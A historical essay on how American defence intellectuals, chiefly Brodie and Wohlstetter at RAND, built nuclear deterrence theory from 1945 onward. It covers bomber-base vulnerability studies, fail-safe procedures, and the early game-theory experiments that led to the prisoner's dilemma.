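# How Nuclear Strategy Was Built, 1945 to 1972, and What AI Strategy Can Learn from It

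## The problem the bomb posed, 1945 to 1950

Nuclear strategy is the study of whom nuclear weapons should threaten, how many a country needs, how it can keep them safe from attack, and what its leaders should do with them in a crisis. Most of the field's vocabulary dates from the quarter-century after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The people who developed it were mainly American civilians (economists, mathematicians, physicists, political scientists) who advised the government on military questions and are usually called defence intellectuals. They had very little evidence to work from, because the only two atomic bombs ever used in war fell three days apart on a country that had already lost and could not reply in kind. In the 2020s some analysts of advanced artificial intelligence went back to this work, hoping to learn how people can reason about a dangerous technology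 before the worst has happened.

A strategy for such a weapon needs a purpose, an account of what the opponent wants and how he will respond, and a rule for how much is enough, since without such a rule every budget is arbitrary. It also needs guidance for leaders in crises and negotiations, when neither side wants a war but either may start one. In 1945 the armed forces had workable answers on these points for tanks, ships and ordinary bombs, but it was far from clear that any of them applied to the atomic bomb.

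### The weapons

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium-235 or plutonium. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split others, and if enough of the metal is close together (the critical mass), the reaction grows rapidly. The bomb has to keep the material below the critical mass until firing, then bring it together and hold it there long enough for a good part of it to react. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a collection of essays from Yale, estimated that the Hiroshima bomb caused total destruction over about four square miles. Some air officers were telling the press that two days of routine bombing could have done as much. Bernard Brodie, the book's editor, agreed, but pointed out that this would take 500 or more bombers, which could do the same damage to 500 cities in the same time if they carried atomic bombs.

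The hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of heavy forms of hydrogen, and its explosive power has no natural limit. President Truman ordered work on it in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, and the United States exploded the first full-scale device in November 1952. It released the energy of about ten million tons of TNT, some 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. As Brodie had explained in 1946, the radius of blast damage grows only with the cube root of the energy, so 700 times the energy means about nine times the radius and about eighty times the area, or some 300 square miles. Brodie had allowed ten Nagasaki-type bombs for destroying New York City, which covers 365 square miles.

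Aircraft and missiles changed the other half of the problem, distance and time. In ordinary bombing, about nine aircraft in ten had to return, and a plane full of fuel could carry few bombs, so a bomber able to fly 6,000 miles non-stop had a useful range of under 1,500. An atomic attack was worth losing the plane and its crew, so the bomber could fly one way and use nearly its whole range. That put New York, 4,800 miles from Moscow, within reach, though the flight still took ten hours or more. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts to its target. The German V-2 of 1944 carried a ton of explosive about 220 miles. The intercontinental missiles that the Soviet Union and the United States began testing in 1957 could travel between the two countries in about half an hour.

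In earlier wars, a government could count on a fairly long interval between when an aggressor's intentions became plain and when he could attack in full force. Bombers had shortened that interval. Well before the long-range missile existed, Frederick Dunn, the political scientist who introduced the Yale essays, expected atomic weapons to cut it almost to zero. Defences offered little protection against atomic bombs. On the best day of London's battle against the German V-1 flying bombs, in August 1944, the defenders shot down 97 of 101. Brodie remarked that if the other four had been atomic bombs, Londoners would not have thought it a good record.

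### Brodie's answer

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before he can use them, and a second strike is the retaliation a country can still deliver after such an attack. A country with many bombs has no second strike if all its bombers are on airfields the enemy can hit. The terms came into common use later, but the reasoning behind them appeared within months of Hiroshima. Brodie was then a 35-year-old naval theorist, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he switched from studying sea power to studying the bomb within days.

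J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. Brodie (1946) started from this remark in *Implications for Military Policy*, his main chapter in the Yale book, and replied that it held only if the attacker had no need to fear retaliation. An attacker who does fear it gains little by destroying the other side's cities a few hours before he loses his own. Even if he were certain to win, he would suffer more than any defeated nation ever had. The retaliation doesn't have to be certain. A good chance of it is enough to restrain him, or even his belief that there is a good chance, because he acts on what he expects. Brodie concluded that the first task of American security policy was to guarantee the ability to retaliate. He wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars,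 and that from now on it "must be to avert them."

This gave the weapon a purpose. Brodie argued that the retaliatory force should live apart from the rest of the country, spread over many large reservations, with its own communications and, where possible, its bombs and aircraft underground. Its commander should have the authority to act alone once he had confirmed that atomic bombs were hitting the country, since the supreme command might be dead. The army and navy would have to fight with what they already had. Brodie called it "pre-atomic thinking" to plan for a small peacetime force that would expand after war broke out, as it had in 1917 and 1941.

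He took it for granted that the bombs would fall on cities. The critical mass sets a minimum size for each explosion, and Brodie expected bombs to stay scarce, so it made no sense to spend one on a ship or an isolated factory. The city, he wrote, was "a made-to-order target". The United States had 92 cities of 100,000 people or more, with about 29 per cent of the population and a much larger share of industry. From this came a rough rule for how much is enough. If 2,000 bombs would wreck either side's economy, it mattered little that one side had 2,000 and the other 6,000. (He did not expect governments to stop there, because nobody could know the critical number in advance.)

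The rule depends on an assumption about targets. If the side with 6,000 bombs aims at the other side's bombers and bomb stores, its surplus matters a great deal, because it may destroy all but a handful of the 2,000 before they leave the ground. Brodie saw this danger, so he wanted the force dispersed and buried, but he doubted that bombing alone could destroy it. Thousands of tons of bombs had failed to put the German V-weapon launching sites out of action, and only occupation had stopped them. So he imagined an attacker landing troops on the enemy's bomb stores. A RAND study of air bases, begun in 1951, would start from the attack he had thought unlikely to succeed, one by bombing alone.

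Brodie's imagined opponent is also thinly drawn. He is an aggressor who calculates his likely losses, and if he is mad, his generals can still do the calculation. Brodie acknowledged that this left out blackmail, which Hitler had used to make bloodless gains by exploiting other governments' horror of war, and which the bomb might encourage. It also left out the danger that once a war had begun, each side would fear that the other was about to use the bomb, and might use its own first. In 1946 Brodie identified these problems of crisis and bargaining but had little more to say about them.

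Even so, later writers have rated the work highly. Schelling (1979), in *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND*, placed him first among the profession's founders "in time and in distinction". Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) acknowledges that some of his predictions were wrong but finds nobody more prescient about the nuclear future. Both judgments seem fair. The scarcity he expected did not last, which removed much of the case for considering only cities as targets. But his central inference, that a force which can survive an attack makes the attack pointless, does not depend on scarcity.

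### The failure of international control

Many readers in 1946 found the approach repellent. They wanted world government, or at least international control of atomic energy, for which many of the atomic scientists were campaigning. *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb* (Zellen, 2015) recounts that Brodie's proposal to rely on the threat of retaliation drew a bitter response from advocates of world government. Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, where Brodie had studied, published a critical review of the book. Brodie and his Yale colleagues did not dismiss international control, and Brodie thought it too early to say that it would fail. But he wanted safeguards that were practically 100 per cent effective, and Dunn explained why. In a world with no bombs, a state that secretly built a few would have a monopoly, so more complete disarmament would increase the reward for cheating.

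The Baruch Plan failed on that point. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onward. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first, settling the controls afterwards, and keeping the veto. Each government was asking the other to act first and trust it to follow. On 30 December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Security Council could not act without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its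 own bomb in August 1949, which met Brodie's condition that more than one power would have the weapon.

### Borrowing from economics

In his 1949 essay "Strategy as a Science", Brodie made the broader complaint that soldiers had no real theory, only lists of principles that assumed what they needed to explain. A recent Canadian list, for example, recommended a "judicious expenditure" of resources to achieve an "effective concentration" at the right time and place. It left out the hard part, which was how to determine what expenditure would be judicious.

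He also explained why battle experience, which soldiers naturally appealed to, was a poor guide. Weapons change so much between wars that the largest decisions concern things nobody has done, most obviously the mass use of atomic bombs. A plan may have succeeded because the enemy blundered. And the evidence from any campaign is so extensive and complicated that people find in it what they expect.

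Economics seemed to him the right model because it studies the same kind of problem, how to get the most from limited means. The services all wanted a "balanced force" and could not define one. Brodie defined it by marginal utility, the extra value of one more unit: a force is balanced when the last increment of each component adds about the same. If $V$ is the fighting value of the whole force, $x_i$ the quantity of component $i$ and $c_i$ its unit cost, the textbook version of the condition is that

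$$\frac{\partial V/\partial x_i}{c_i}$$

is equal for every component. Where it is unequal, moving a dollar from the lower to the higher buys more defence. The Navy had acted on this by instinct in 1944, when it cut submarine production because its submarines had sunk so many Japanese ships that they were running short of targets. Their record was superb and the next one was worth little. Before Pearl Harbor instinct had failed. The Navy gave its battleships enough anti-aircraft guns to "cover" each quarter of the ship and stopped, although one more gun would have been worth more than much else on the deck.

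The difficulty is $V$, which has a value only for a particular war against a particular enemy. Brodie admitted that estimating it would be "anything but easy". As a safeguard, he proposed choosing, other things being equal, the policy that would do the least damage if the prediction behind it turned out wrong, an idea he credited to an economist in government. He also doubted that game theory, the new mathematics of conflict, could be applied directly to military strategy. Much of the next decade's work was done without either caution. Mahnken and Maiolo (2008), who reprint the essay in their reader *Strategic Studies*, credit it with setting the agenda for much early nuclear thought. They note that Brodie later saw how far the scientific approach neglected politics and society.

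### RAND

An organisation that could do such work already existed. During the war British and American scientists had practised what the British called operational research, the analysis of combat data to improve tactics. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* gives the best-known case. British airmen set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet, because a U-boat that sighted an aircraft usually had time to dive that far. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett and his colleagues noticed that the airmen couldn't see a submarine at that depth and would miss it anyway. They could hit only submarines that dived late and were still at about 25 feet. Resetting the charges to 25 feet improved the results so much that captured crews thought the British had a new explosive.

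General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, feared that the scientists would go home when the war ended. Civil service pay was too low to keep them, and he thought the work was too secret for a university. On 1 October 1945, at Hamilton Field near San Francisco, he promised ten million dollars from his unspent wartime research budget to a new group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company that would study intercontinental warfare. Arthur Raymond, Douglas's chief engineer, named it RAND, for "research and development". RAND advised the Air Force on what to buy, which was awkward for a group inside an aircraft manufacturer. In May 1948 it became an independent non-profit corporation, keeping its Air Force contract and raising working capital with help from the Ford Foundation.

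By the autumn of 1947 RAND had a staff of 150. Its first staff were engineers, mathematicians and physicists. Early that year Olaf Helmer, a mathematician and logician, suggested that military problems also needed economists and political scientists, and John Williams, who ran the mathematics division, took up the idea. The mixture suited game theory and systems analysis, the two methods that *The Science of Strategy* singles out as RAND's signature. Systems analysis compares whole alternative forces by cost and effect against an opponent who responds. Brodie joined at the start of the 1950s.

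Civilians developed nuclear strategy partly for the reasons Brodie gave in 1949. Officers won promotion for command, their war college courses lasted eight to ten months and covered strategy only in part, and rank discouraged argument (he put "the stage of infallibility" at about the fourth star). The historian Lawrence Freedman, in an essay that Mahnken and Maiolo also reprint, adds that the older civilian students of strategy, trained in history and politics, doubted that nuclear strength could be put to military use against an enemy who had it too. Governments were making commitments that assumed it could, and economists and engineers, who had methods to offer, took up the problem.

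The newcomers had no more experience of nuclear war than the generals did, and they could not check their ideas against results, which was what had made the wartime work reliable. Blackett could change the depth setting on depth charges and count the submarines sunk, but nobody could test a theory of deterrence that way. Brodie thought that even Blackett, with all his training, had gone wrong when he reasoned from earlier bombing to the atomic bomb. Freedman criticises the newcomers for concentrating on what was novel about nuclear war and working through scenarios with hardly any recognisable politics in them.

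RAND worked for the Air Force, the only service with the atomic bomb, so its staff had secret information and direct access to the people who made nuclear plans. The Air Force was RAND's only client throughout the 1950s, according to Austin Long's 2008 monograph for RAND. An analyst who concluded that the country needed fewer bombers would have to explain this to the service that flew them and paid his salary.

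## How an air base study became a theory of deterrence, 1951 to 1958

In 1950 the Air Force rejected the first large systems analysis that RAND had done for it. Edwin Paxson, the mathematician in charge, had spent the late 1940s looking for the bomber force that would do the most damage to the Soviet Union for a fixed budget. Because atomic bombs were scarce and aircraft comparatively cheap, he concluded that the best option was to swamp the Soviet defences with slow turboprop aircraft, most of which would carry no atomic bomb. The Air Force wanted fast jets. Many of its senior officers were pilots and could be expected to dislike the idea, but they also objected, with good reason, that Paxson's team had priced the aircraft and put no value on the crews who would die in them.

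The bomber studies had another gap, which took longer to come to light. Nobody had worked through a Soviet attack designed to destroy American bombers on the ground. Albert Wohlstetter described the problem in a 1968 letter to the British historian Michael Howard (printed in *Nuclear Heuristics*, Zarate and Sokolski 2009). RAND's bomber analysts had studied how American bombers would fare against Soviet fighters and missiles, while its air defence analysts had studied Soviet bombers against American fighters. If the air defence analysts included American bomber bases among the Soviet targets at all, they treated them as extra targets in a raid on cities and industry.

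### The base study

In May 1951 Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, gave Wohlstetter a question from the Air Force about how the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the nuclear bombers, should arrange its overseas bases. Wohlstetter was 37. He had studied mathematical logic and then managed research at a company that tried and failed to mass-produce prefabricated houses. Robert Zarate, in his introduction to *Nuclear Heuristics*, recounts that Wohlstetter at first took the question for routine logistics but changed his mind over a weekend. He worked on it with two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and an aeronautical engineer, Robert Lutz. A lot of money depended on the answer, since Congress had voted $3.5 billion for bases at home and abroad in fiscal year 1952 alone.

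Their full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), is usually known by its RAND number, R-266. It starts from the force that the Air Force had planned for 1956. Most of that force consisted of B-47s, medium jet bombers that could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. SAC expected to have about 1,600 of them (counting the reconnaissance version), some 300 larger B-36s, a first wing of B-52s and 720 tankers. In peacetime most of the bombers would live on 30 bases in the United States, between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from Soviet industry by the routes they would have to fly. A B-47 could not cover that distance unaided. When war broke out, nearly all the combat-ready wings would therefore move to about 70 overseas bases. Roughly half of these were operating bases, where bombers would live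 between raids, and the rest were staging bases, where they would stop on the way. (The body of the report counts 82, including fighter and emergency fields.)

Wohlstetter and his colleagues compared possible base systems by four distances: from the base to the targets, to good entry points into the Soviet defences, to the source of supplies in the United States, and to the airfields from which the enemy could attack the base. They then worked out how each distance affected the cost of a campaign and the number of bombers lost.

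The cost of a bomber system rose steeply with distance to the target. With tankers to extend its range, a B-47 system cost three times as much at 3,600 nautical miles as at 1,750, five times as much at 4,200 and ten times as much at 5,200. Refuelling on the ground was far cheaper, since a refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of buying and running a wing of bombers.

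The entry points mattered because the short routes from America reach Russia from the north. If all the bombers came that way, the Soviet Union could concentrate its day fighters there. Bases around the Soviet periphery would force it to spread them out, and bombers coming from the south could fly more of the way in darkness, when the defenders had fewer usable fighters. It cost over 50 per cent more to keep a wing on an overseas operating base than at home, but supplying a more distant base added little to that.

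Judged by these three distances, a mixture of home and forward bases looked attractive, and a bomber close to its target looked best. The fourth distance made closeness a disadvantage, because a base within easy reach of Soviet targets is also within easy reach of Soviet bombers. A third of the planned operating bases lay inside the radius of Soviet light bombers, and all of them lay inside that of medium bombers. About five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar cover was poor. One 40-kiloton bomb, less than three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft, buildings, supplies and people exposed on most bases, assuming a typical miss of 4,000 feet.

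The American bases were in danger too. Eighteen of the 30 were near the coasts or the Canadian border and could expect less than two hours' warning, some of them less than one. Wohlstetter and colleagues calculated that a mass raid that aimed 120 bombs at SAC could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers. If the crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the loss fell below 20 per cent. Bombers that survived at home and then moved to overseas bases would have too little warning to escape, and a small number of bombs would destroy most of them.

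The team also assessed the overseas bases with added radar, fighters, blast shelters and wider spacing between parked aircraft. These defences raised the cost per bomber bought by 30 per cent but cut the cost per surviving bomber by 35 per cent, which implies that the surviving share about doubled. They were worth having, but they depended on the enemy's attack staying within the expected limits. If SAC doubled its bases, the Soviet Union could double the bombs it sent, and a bigger bomb would cancel the benefit of wider spacing. A bomber avoided this problem if it was elsewhere when the bomb fell. If it only refuelled at a base near the Soviet Union, it would spend just two or three hours on the ground, at irregular times, and dummy aircraft could make it hard for the enemy to tell which fields were occupied.

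The final comparison put four systems through the same campaign, the destruction of a set of Soviet industrial targets while Soviet bombers attacked SAC.

| System | Where the bombers live in wartime | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas operating bases | Close to the Soviet Union | In the middle on cost if the Soviet Union sends 30 bombs against SAC; as costly as air refuelling if it sends 120 |
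| Intermediate overseas operating bases | Overseas, farther back | The worst of the four, with long flights and bombers still exposed |
| Air refuelling only | United States | Safe bases, but most of the budget goes on tankers |
| Ground refuelling overseas | United States | The cheapest, and little affected by the size of the Soviet attack |

In one version of the campaign, before counting Soviet attacks on the bases, destroying 80 per cent of the targets cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling. The compromise of moving the operating bases back some distance gave the worst result. The bombers had farther to fly and were hardly safer, since an atomic attacker needs to reach a base only once.

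### Giving the other side the benefit of the doubt

Anyone who disliked these results could dispute the numbers behind them. Wohlstetter guarded against this with a fortiori analysis, in which the analyst settles each doubtful point in favour of the option he expects to lose. If it loses anyway, correcting the assumptions can only make it lose by more. The team therefore left the cost of bombers that failed to meet their tankers out of its analysis of the air-refuelled system. Wohlstetter recalled in his letter to Howard that, for the overseas bases, the team showed the effects of as few as 30 bombs of 40 kilotons, when American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with a stockpile of 400, many of them far larger. Most of the attacking aircraft in the study were TU-4s, piston-engined bombers modelled on the American B-29.

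RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, an outline of method, uses the base study as an example and says that an analyst facing many uncertainties should try to invent a sturdier system as well as judge the existing ones. Wohlstetter's team did some of this when they took a procedure the Air Force already had in mind for its heavy bombers, extended it to the medium bombers, and worked out how to defend the fuel stops.

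A fortiori analysis protects a conclusion only against errors in assumptions that the analyst has biased against that conclusion. The team did this with Soviet bombs and aircraft, but much less with Soviet planning, since it assumed the attacker would target the bombers and coordinate his raids well. That was prudent, but it meant the study could show only what a capable enemy might do, not whether the Soviet government would ever want to do it.

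The Air Force received the main results in March 1953, in a top secret staff report (R-244-S), and many officers resisted them. The team gave over 90 briefings, particularly to specialists in war plans and operations, and a committee of the Air Staff spent months checking the data. Wohlstetter thought this work was unavoidable, because most officers had guessed the opposite of what the study found and he did not believe a better guess from a civilian would have changed their minds.

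Zarate's introduction, which is sympathetic to Wohlstetter, credits him with persuading the Air Force by late 1953 to accept the main conclusion and begin planning to move SAC's primary bases home. R-266, finished in April 1954, calls the old plan the "formerly programmed system" but says only that the Air Force seemed to be contemplating home bases for some of its medium bomber wings. It attributes the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile and acknowledges that the plan for the heavy bombers had resembled its own proposal from the start. The study probably sped up a change already under way, and that change was probably less complete in 1954 than Zarate suggests.

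### From bases to deterrence

The base study had measured success by the cost of destroying Soviet industry, so it treated a bomber lost on the ground much like one shot down, as a waste of money. It was not designed to examine deterrence, but its result raised the question of whether SAC could deter a Soviet attack. Brodie's 1946 argument required a force that could retaliate, and he had doubted that bombing alone could destroy one. If 120 bombs could destroy most of SAC's medium bombers in a morning, a Soviet government might have little retaliation to fear.

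Wohlstetter, Hoffman and Rowen took up this question in a second study, finished in September 1956. By then both countries had hydrogen bombs, and American intelligence expected Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. The summary, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), also called R-290, concluded that a sensibly planned Soviet surprise attack could prevent any sizeable American retaliation, even if Soviet capabilities were lower than intelligence estimated.

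It found four weaknesses in the American force. The bombers were unprotected and stood on relatively few fields, so a raid small enough to escape recognition could still destroy them. The radar network had large holes. SAC reacted to warnings too slowly to get its aircraft away. Any aircraft that escaped would have trouble regrouping for an attack, and a second Soviet raid could stop them altogether.

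RAND recommended some fifty measures. The radar boundary should be extended to the south, and SAC should move its units well inside it, spreading and sheltering them so that the enemy would have to send a larger and more visible raid. Crews should be ready to leave at short notice. Spare airfields and better communications would let the survivors regroup. Missiles would give only minutes of warning, but they were still inaccurate enough for blast shelters to help protect aircraft and key personnel. The whole programme would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence, and the urgent items would cost less than $60 million. Paul Weidlinger, an engineer working with the team, designed an underground missile silo to withstand a blast pressure of 200 pounds per square inch, when the accepted limit for any structure was 30 or 40.

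High-level war games had produced a more comforting result, in which the Soviet Union devastated the United States and SAC devastated the Soviet Union in return. RAND explained that the games came out this way because the organisers had assumed that warning would arrive, and had often exercised the American defences by sending the attackers straight into them, when a real attacker would fly around or under them.

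R-290's most important step was to judge deterrence by the force left after an attack. Americans usually compared the number of Soviet bombers with their own, and answered each new Soviet aircraft by building more. This comparison was irrelevant to deterrence, because one bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy a great many modern ones on a runway. A large unprotected SAC could even be worse than useless, since it threatened the Soviet Union but could not survive an attack. RAND wrote that an enemy facing such a force "could win if and only if he struck first."

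RAND accepted that the same reasoning applied to the Soviet Union, which could protect its bombers too. The United States therefore could not count on destroying them even if it struck first. Some people proposed solving SAC's vulnerability by pre-emption, hitting the Soviet force when it seemed about to attack. RAND replied that the American government was unlikely to decide quickly or secretly enough. RAND regarded the ability to protect a retaliatory force as the most important source of stability, and Schelling later built on this point in his theory of surprise attack.

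Sending bombers into the air at the first sign of trouble protects them, but some will take off because of a false alarm. If they fly towards Russia with orders to continue unless recalled, one broken radio may be enough to start a war. Wohlstetter's team recommended the opposite rule, called fail-safe. The bombers take off on an uncertain warning, fly to a set point, and turn back unless they receive an order to go on. A broken radio then removes one bomber from the attack. The rule's weakness was that a real attack might cut communications with many bombers at once, but it let SAC act on doubtful warnings without committing itself to war.

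### The delicate balance

These studies were secret. The public learned of the argument from *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), a RAND paper that appeared in a shorter version in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. Its target was the belief, common to Churchill, Kennan, Kissinger and most other writers on the subject, that two countries with hydrogen bombs would deter each other more or less automatically. Wohlstetter thought deterrence feasible but difficult, and he set out six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

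1. It must operate in peacetime for years, within a budget and without serious accidents or false alarms.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. The bombers or missiles must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission.
5. They must get past the fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
6. They must destroy the target, even if the enemy has sheltered or evacuated it.

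The enemy can prepare for all of these and concentrate his effort where the force is weakest. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 bombers are in good order and 70 per cent of those remaining clear each of the last five hurdles. About 168 then destroy their targets. If the enemy cuts the share that clears just one of those hurdles to 5 per cent, only about 12 do.

Writers who thought retaliation was easy had usually overlooked some of the obstacles. Many believed, for example, that a third of SAC's bombers were always in the air, but the public record showed an average of 31 flying hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, and some of those aircraft carried no bombs. Others assumed the Soviet Union would attack in ways that suited the defender, such as en masse over the Arctic through the main radar line. Wohlstetter called these "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". He was just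 as suspicious of claims for new American weapons, and noted that the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957.

The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had 10,000 warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He calculated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters that a bomb could destroy only by digging its crater under them, each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack.

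He did not show his working in the paper, but a simple reconstruction gives an idea of what the figure requires. Ten thousand missiles against ten bombers is 1,000 missiles each. If every missile has the same independent chance $p$ of destroying its target, the bomber's chance of surviving is

$$S=(1-p)^{1000}.$$

For $S$ to be one in a million, $p$ need only be about 1.4 per cent. (At 1.5 per cent the odds are already about one in 3.7 million.) Now suppose that the missiles are reliable and scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern. If $r$ is the radius of the crater and $c$ the distance within which half the missiles land, then

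$$p=1-2^{-(r/c)^2},$$

and 1.4 per cent corresponds to a typical miss of about seven times the crater's radius. Missiles that bad would still do the job if there were a thousand of them for each bomber.

The reconstruction also shows how much depends on accuracy. If the typical miss doubles, each bomber's chance of surviving rises from one in a million to about one in 32, and the chance that at least one of the ten survives is about 27 per cent. Wohlstetter was right that Rovere's case could not be settled without numbers, but he himself called the numbers he needed "wildly uncertain". An example with a thousand missiles for every bomber also could not show how precarious the actual balance was in 1958.

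*On the Value of Overseas Bases* (Wohlstetter, 1960) argued that an attacker could time missiles to hit the United States and its overseas bases together without giving the bases time to fire back. Some officers thought the attacker could not avoid giving warning. If he destroyed the bases first, the United States would be warned, and if he timed all his missiles to land together, the first launches would give the bases time to fire. Wohlstetter considered one missile flying from Vladivostok to San Francisco in 24 minutes and another flying from Vladivostok to Okinawa, timed to land with it. Radar in Alaska would detect the first missile after 11 minutes, three minutes before the second was launched. In those three minutes the Americans would have to recognise the attack, decide to retaliate, send the order, and get a missile from Okinawa to Vladivostok, and the flight alone would take longer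 than that. Wohlstetter also opposed firing missiles on radar evidence at all, because nobody could reliably call them back, and he wanted forces that could survive an attack without having to be fired on warning.

### Would anyone take the risk?

Wohlstetter criticised by name, among others, P. M. S. Blackett, whose wartime work on depth charges had helped to establish operational research. In a 1956 book, Blackett had doubted that the Americans could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. They could, but this was secret, and Wohlstetter used the mistake to show how easily an able outsider could go wrong. In a 1962 reply, quoted by Zarate in *Nuclear Heuristics*, Blackett complained that Wohlstetter gave too much attention to the circumstances in which a nuclear attack would be "both rational and sane", and doubted that Wohlstetter had ever imagined himself giving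 the order for one.

This was a serious objection, because showing that an attack would probably succeed does not show that a government would order it. Even a very successful attack might leave a few bombers to retaliate, and a few hydrogen bombs on Soviet cities would be a catastrophe. A leader would also have to risk his country on calculations that nobody had ever tested.

Wohlstetter's answer, which he had been developing since the mid-1950s, was that governments compare risks. A gamble that would look insane in peacetime may look reasonable to a government facing certain defeat. His main evidence was Pearl Harbor, on which Roberta Wohlstetter was writing a study that would become the standard work. In late November 1941 an American Army staff conference judged a Japanese attack improbable because the hazards to Japan were too great. RAND noted in 1956 that Japanese planners had been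 debating since April whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, and that they went ahead although most of them took the gloomier view. Admiral Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, compared Japan to a patient who might die in surgery but would waste away without it. Wohlstetter imagined the Soviet Union in a similar position, losing a war on its borders or facing a spreading revolt in Eastern Europe. A protected force was meant to make a nuclear attack look like the worst choice even then.

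The case supports Wohlstetter's point that governments sometimes take enormous risks when they think waiting is worse, and that their opponents may fail to see it coming. It gives much weaker support for applying that point to nuclear war. In 1941 the United States could not destroy Japan's cities within a day, whatever happened to its fleet, and Japan's leaders could hope for a negotiated end. A Soviet leader in 1958 could lose Moscow within a day. Wohlstetter wanted insurance against a Soviet attack, though he did not claim that one was likely, and R-290 expressly denied that one was imminent. At 5 per cent of SAC's planned spending, the insurance was a good buy even if Blackett was right about Soviet leaders. Calling the existing balance "delicate" was harder to justify, because that depended on how willing those leaders were to gamble.

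Howard, who described himself as one of Wohlstetter's critics, disagreed about the facts. His history of nuclear strategy, as Wohlstetter summarised it in his 1968 letter, suggested that the Soviet Union could not have attacked the United States until fairly late, perhaps not until it had thermonuclear weapons in quantity or even intercontinental missiles. If so, the base study had found a real weakness that the Soviet Union could not yet exploit. Wohlstetter answered that before 1955 the Soviet Union had enough aircraft and bombs to do great damage to American cities, and that a fraction of them would have been enough against SAC.

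Wohlstetter seems to have the stronger case on the overseas bases, which lay within reach of ordinary Soviet bombers. His case is less clear for the bases in the United States. Wohlstetter and colleagues had themselves pointed out that all of them were too far away for a TU-4 to attack and return without refuelling. The Soviet Union would have had to refuel its bombers on the way or send them on one-way missions, and still achieve surprise.

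Wohlstetter's evidence that it could do so came from American intelligence estimates. He trusted them partly because he thought they had usually been too low. In the same letter he used Blackett's own wartime teaching against critics who worked without secret information. Blackett had written that it was absurd to settle a question about submarines and aircraft by reasoning alone, without data on how both sides operated. The rule was sound, but it applied to Wohlstetter as well. He had detailed records of how SAC moved, fuelled and parked its bombers, and nothing comparable for the Soviet force or for the people who would decide whether to use it.

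## Game theory and the fear of surprise attack, 1950 to 1966

Wohlstetter and his colleagues studied whether a surprise attack could succeed. Whether a government would order one depended partly on what it expected the other government to do. RAND had a branch of mathematics for such problems, game theory, which studies decisions in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set it out in a 1944 book. Their strongest results concerned two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann had proved that each player in such a game has a strategy that guarantees him a certain average result, however well his opponent plays, and that a good opponent can hold him to exactly that. The player therefore doesn't need to know what his opponent is thinking, though he may have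 to pick his moves at random, with fixed odds, so that nobody can predict them. The theory of zero-sum games suited problems such as when a fighter pilot should open fire on a bomber.

The zero-sum model did not suit two countries with nuclear weapons, because both would lose a nuclear war. It cannot represent even deterrence, because a country that threatens retaliation is threatening an outcome that would hurt both sides, and a zero-sum game has no such outcome. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, wrote that interests are completely opposed only in a war of extermination. He was willing to call every other conflict either "precarious partnership" or "incomplete antagonism". This was not obvious even to John Strachey, a former British war minister who had once been a leading Marxist economist. He told Schelling that until he read the book he had thought of conflict and common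 interest as separable.

### An experiment at RAND

In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two RAND mathematicians, tested how people behave in a game that is not zero-sum. The prediction they were testing came from John Nash, a Princeton graduate student, who had defined an equilibrium for such games: a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the same game 100 times. One was the economist Armen Alchian and the other was John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics division. Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* lists the payoffs:

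| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | Alchian 0.5, Williams 1 | Alchian −1, Williams 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | Alchian 1, Williams −1 | Alchian 0, Williams 0.5 |

Alchian does better by defecting whether Williams cooperates (1 against 0.5) or defects (0 against −1), and Williams also does better by defecting whatever Alchian does. Joint defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although each man would earn half a point more if both cooperated. The mathematician Albert Tucker soon presented the game as a story about two prisoners, each tempted to confess whatever the other does, and it became known as the prisoner's dilemma.

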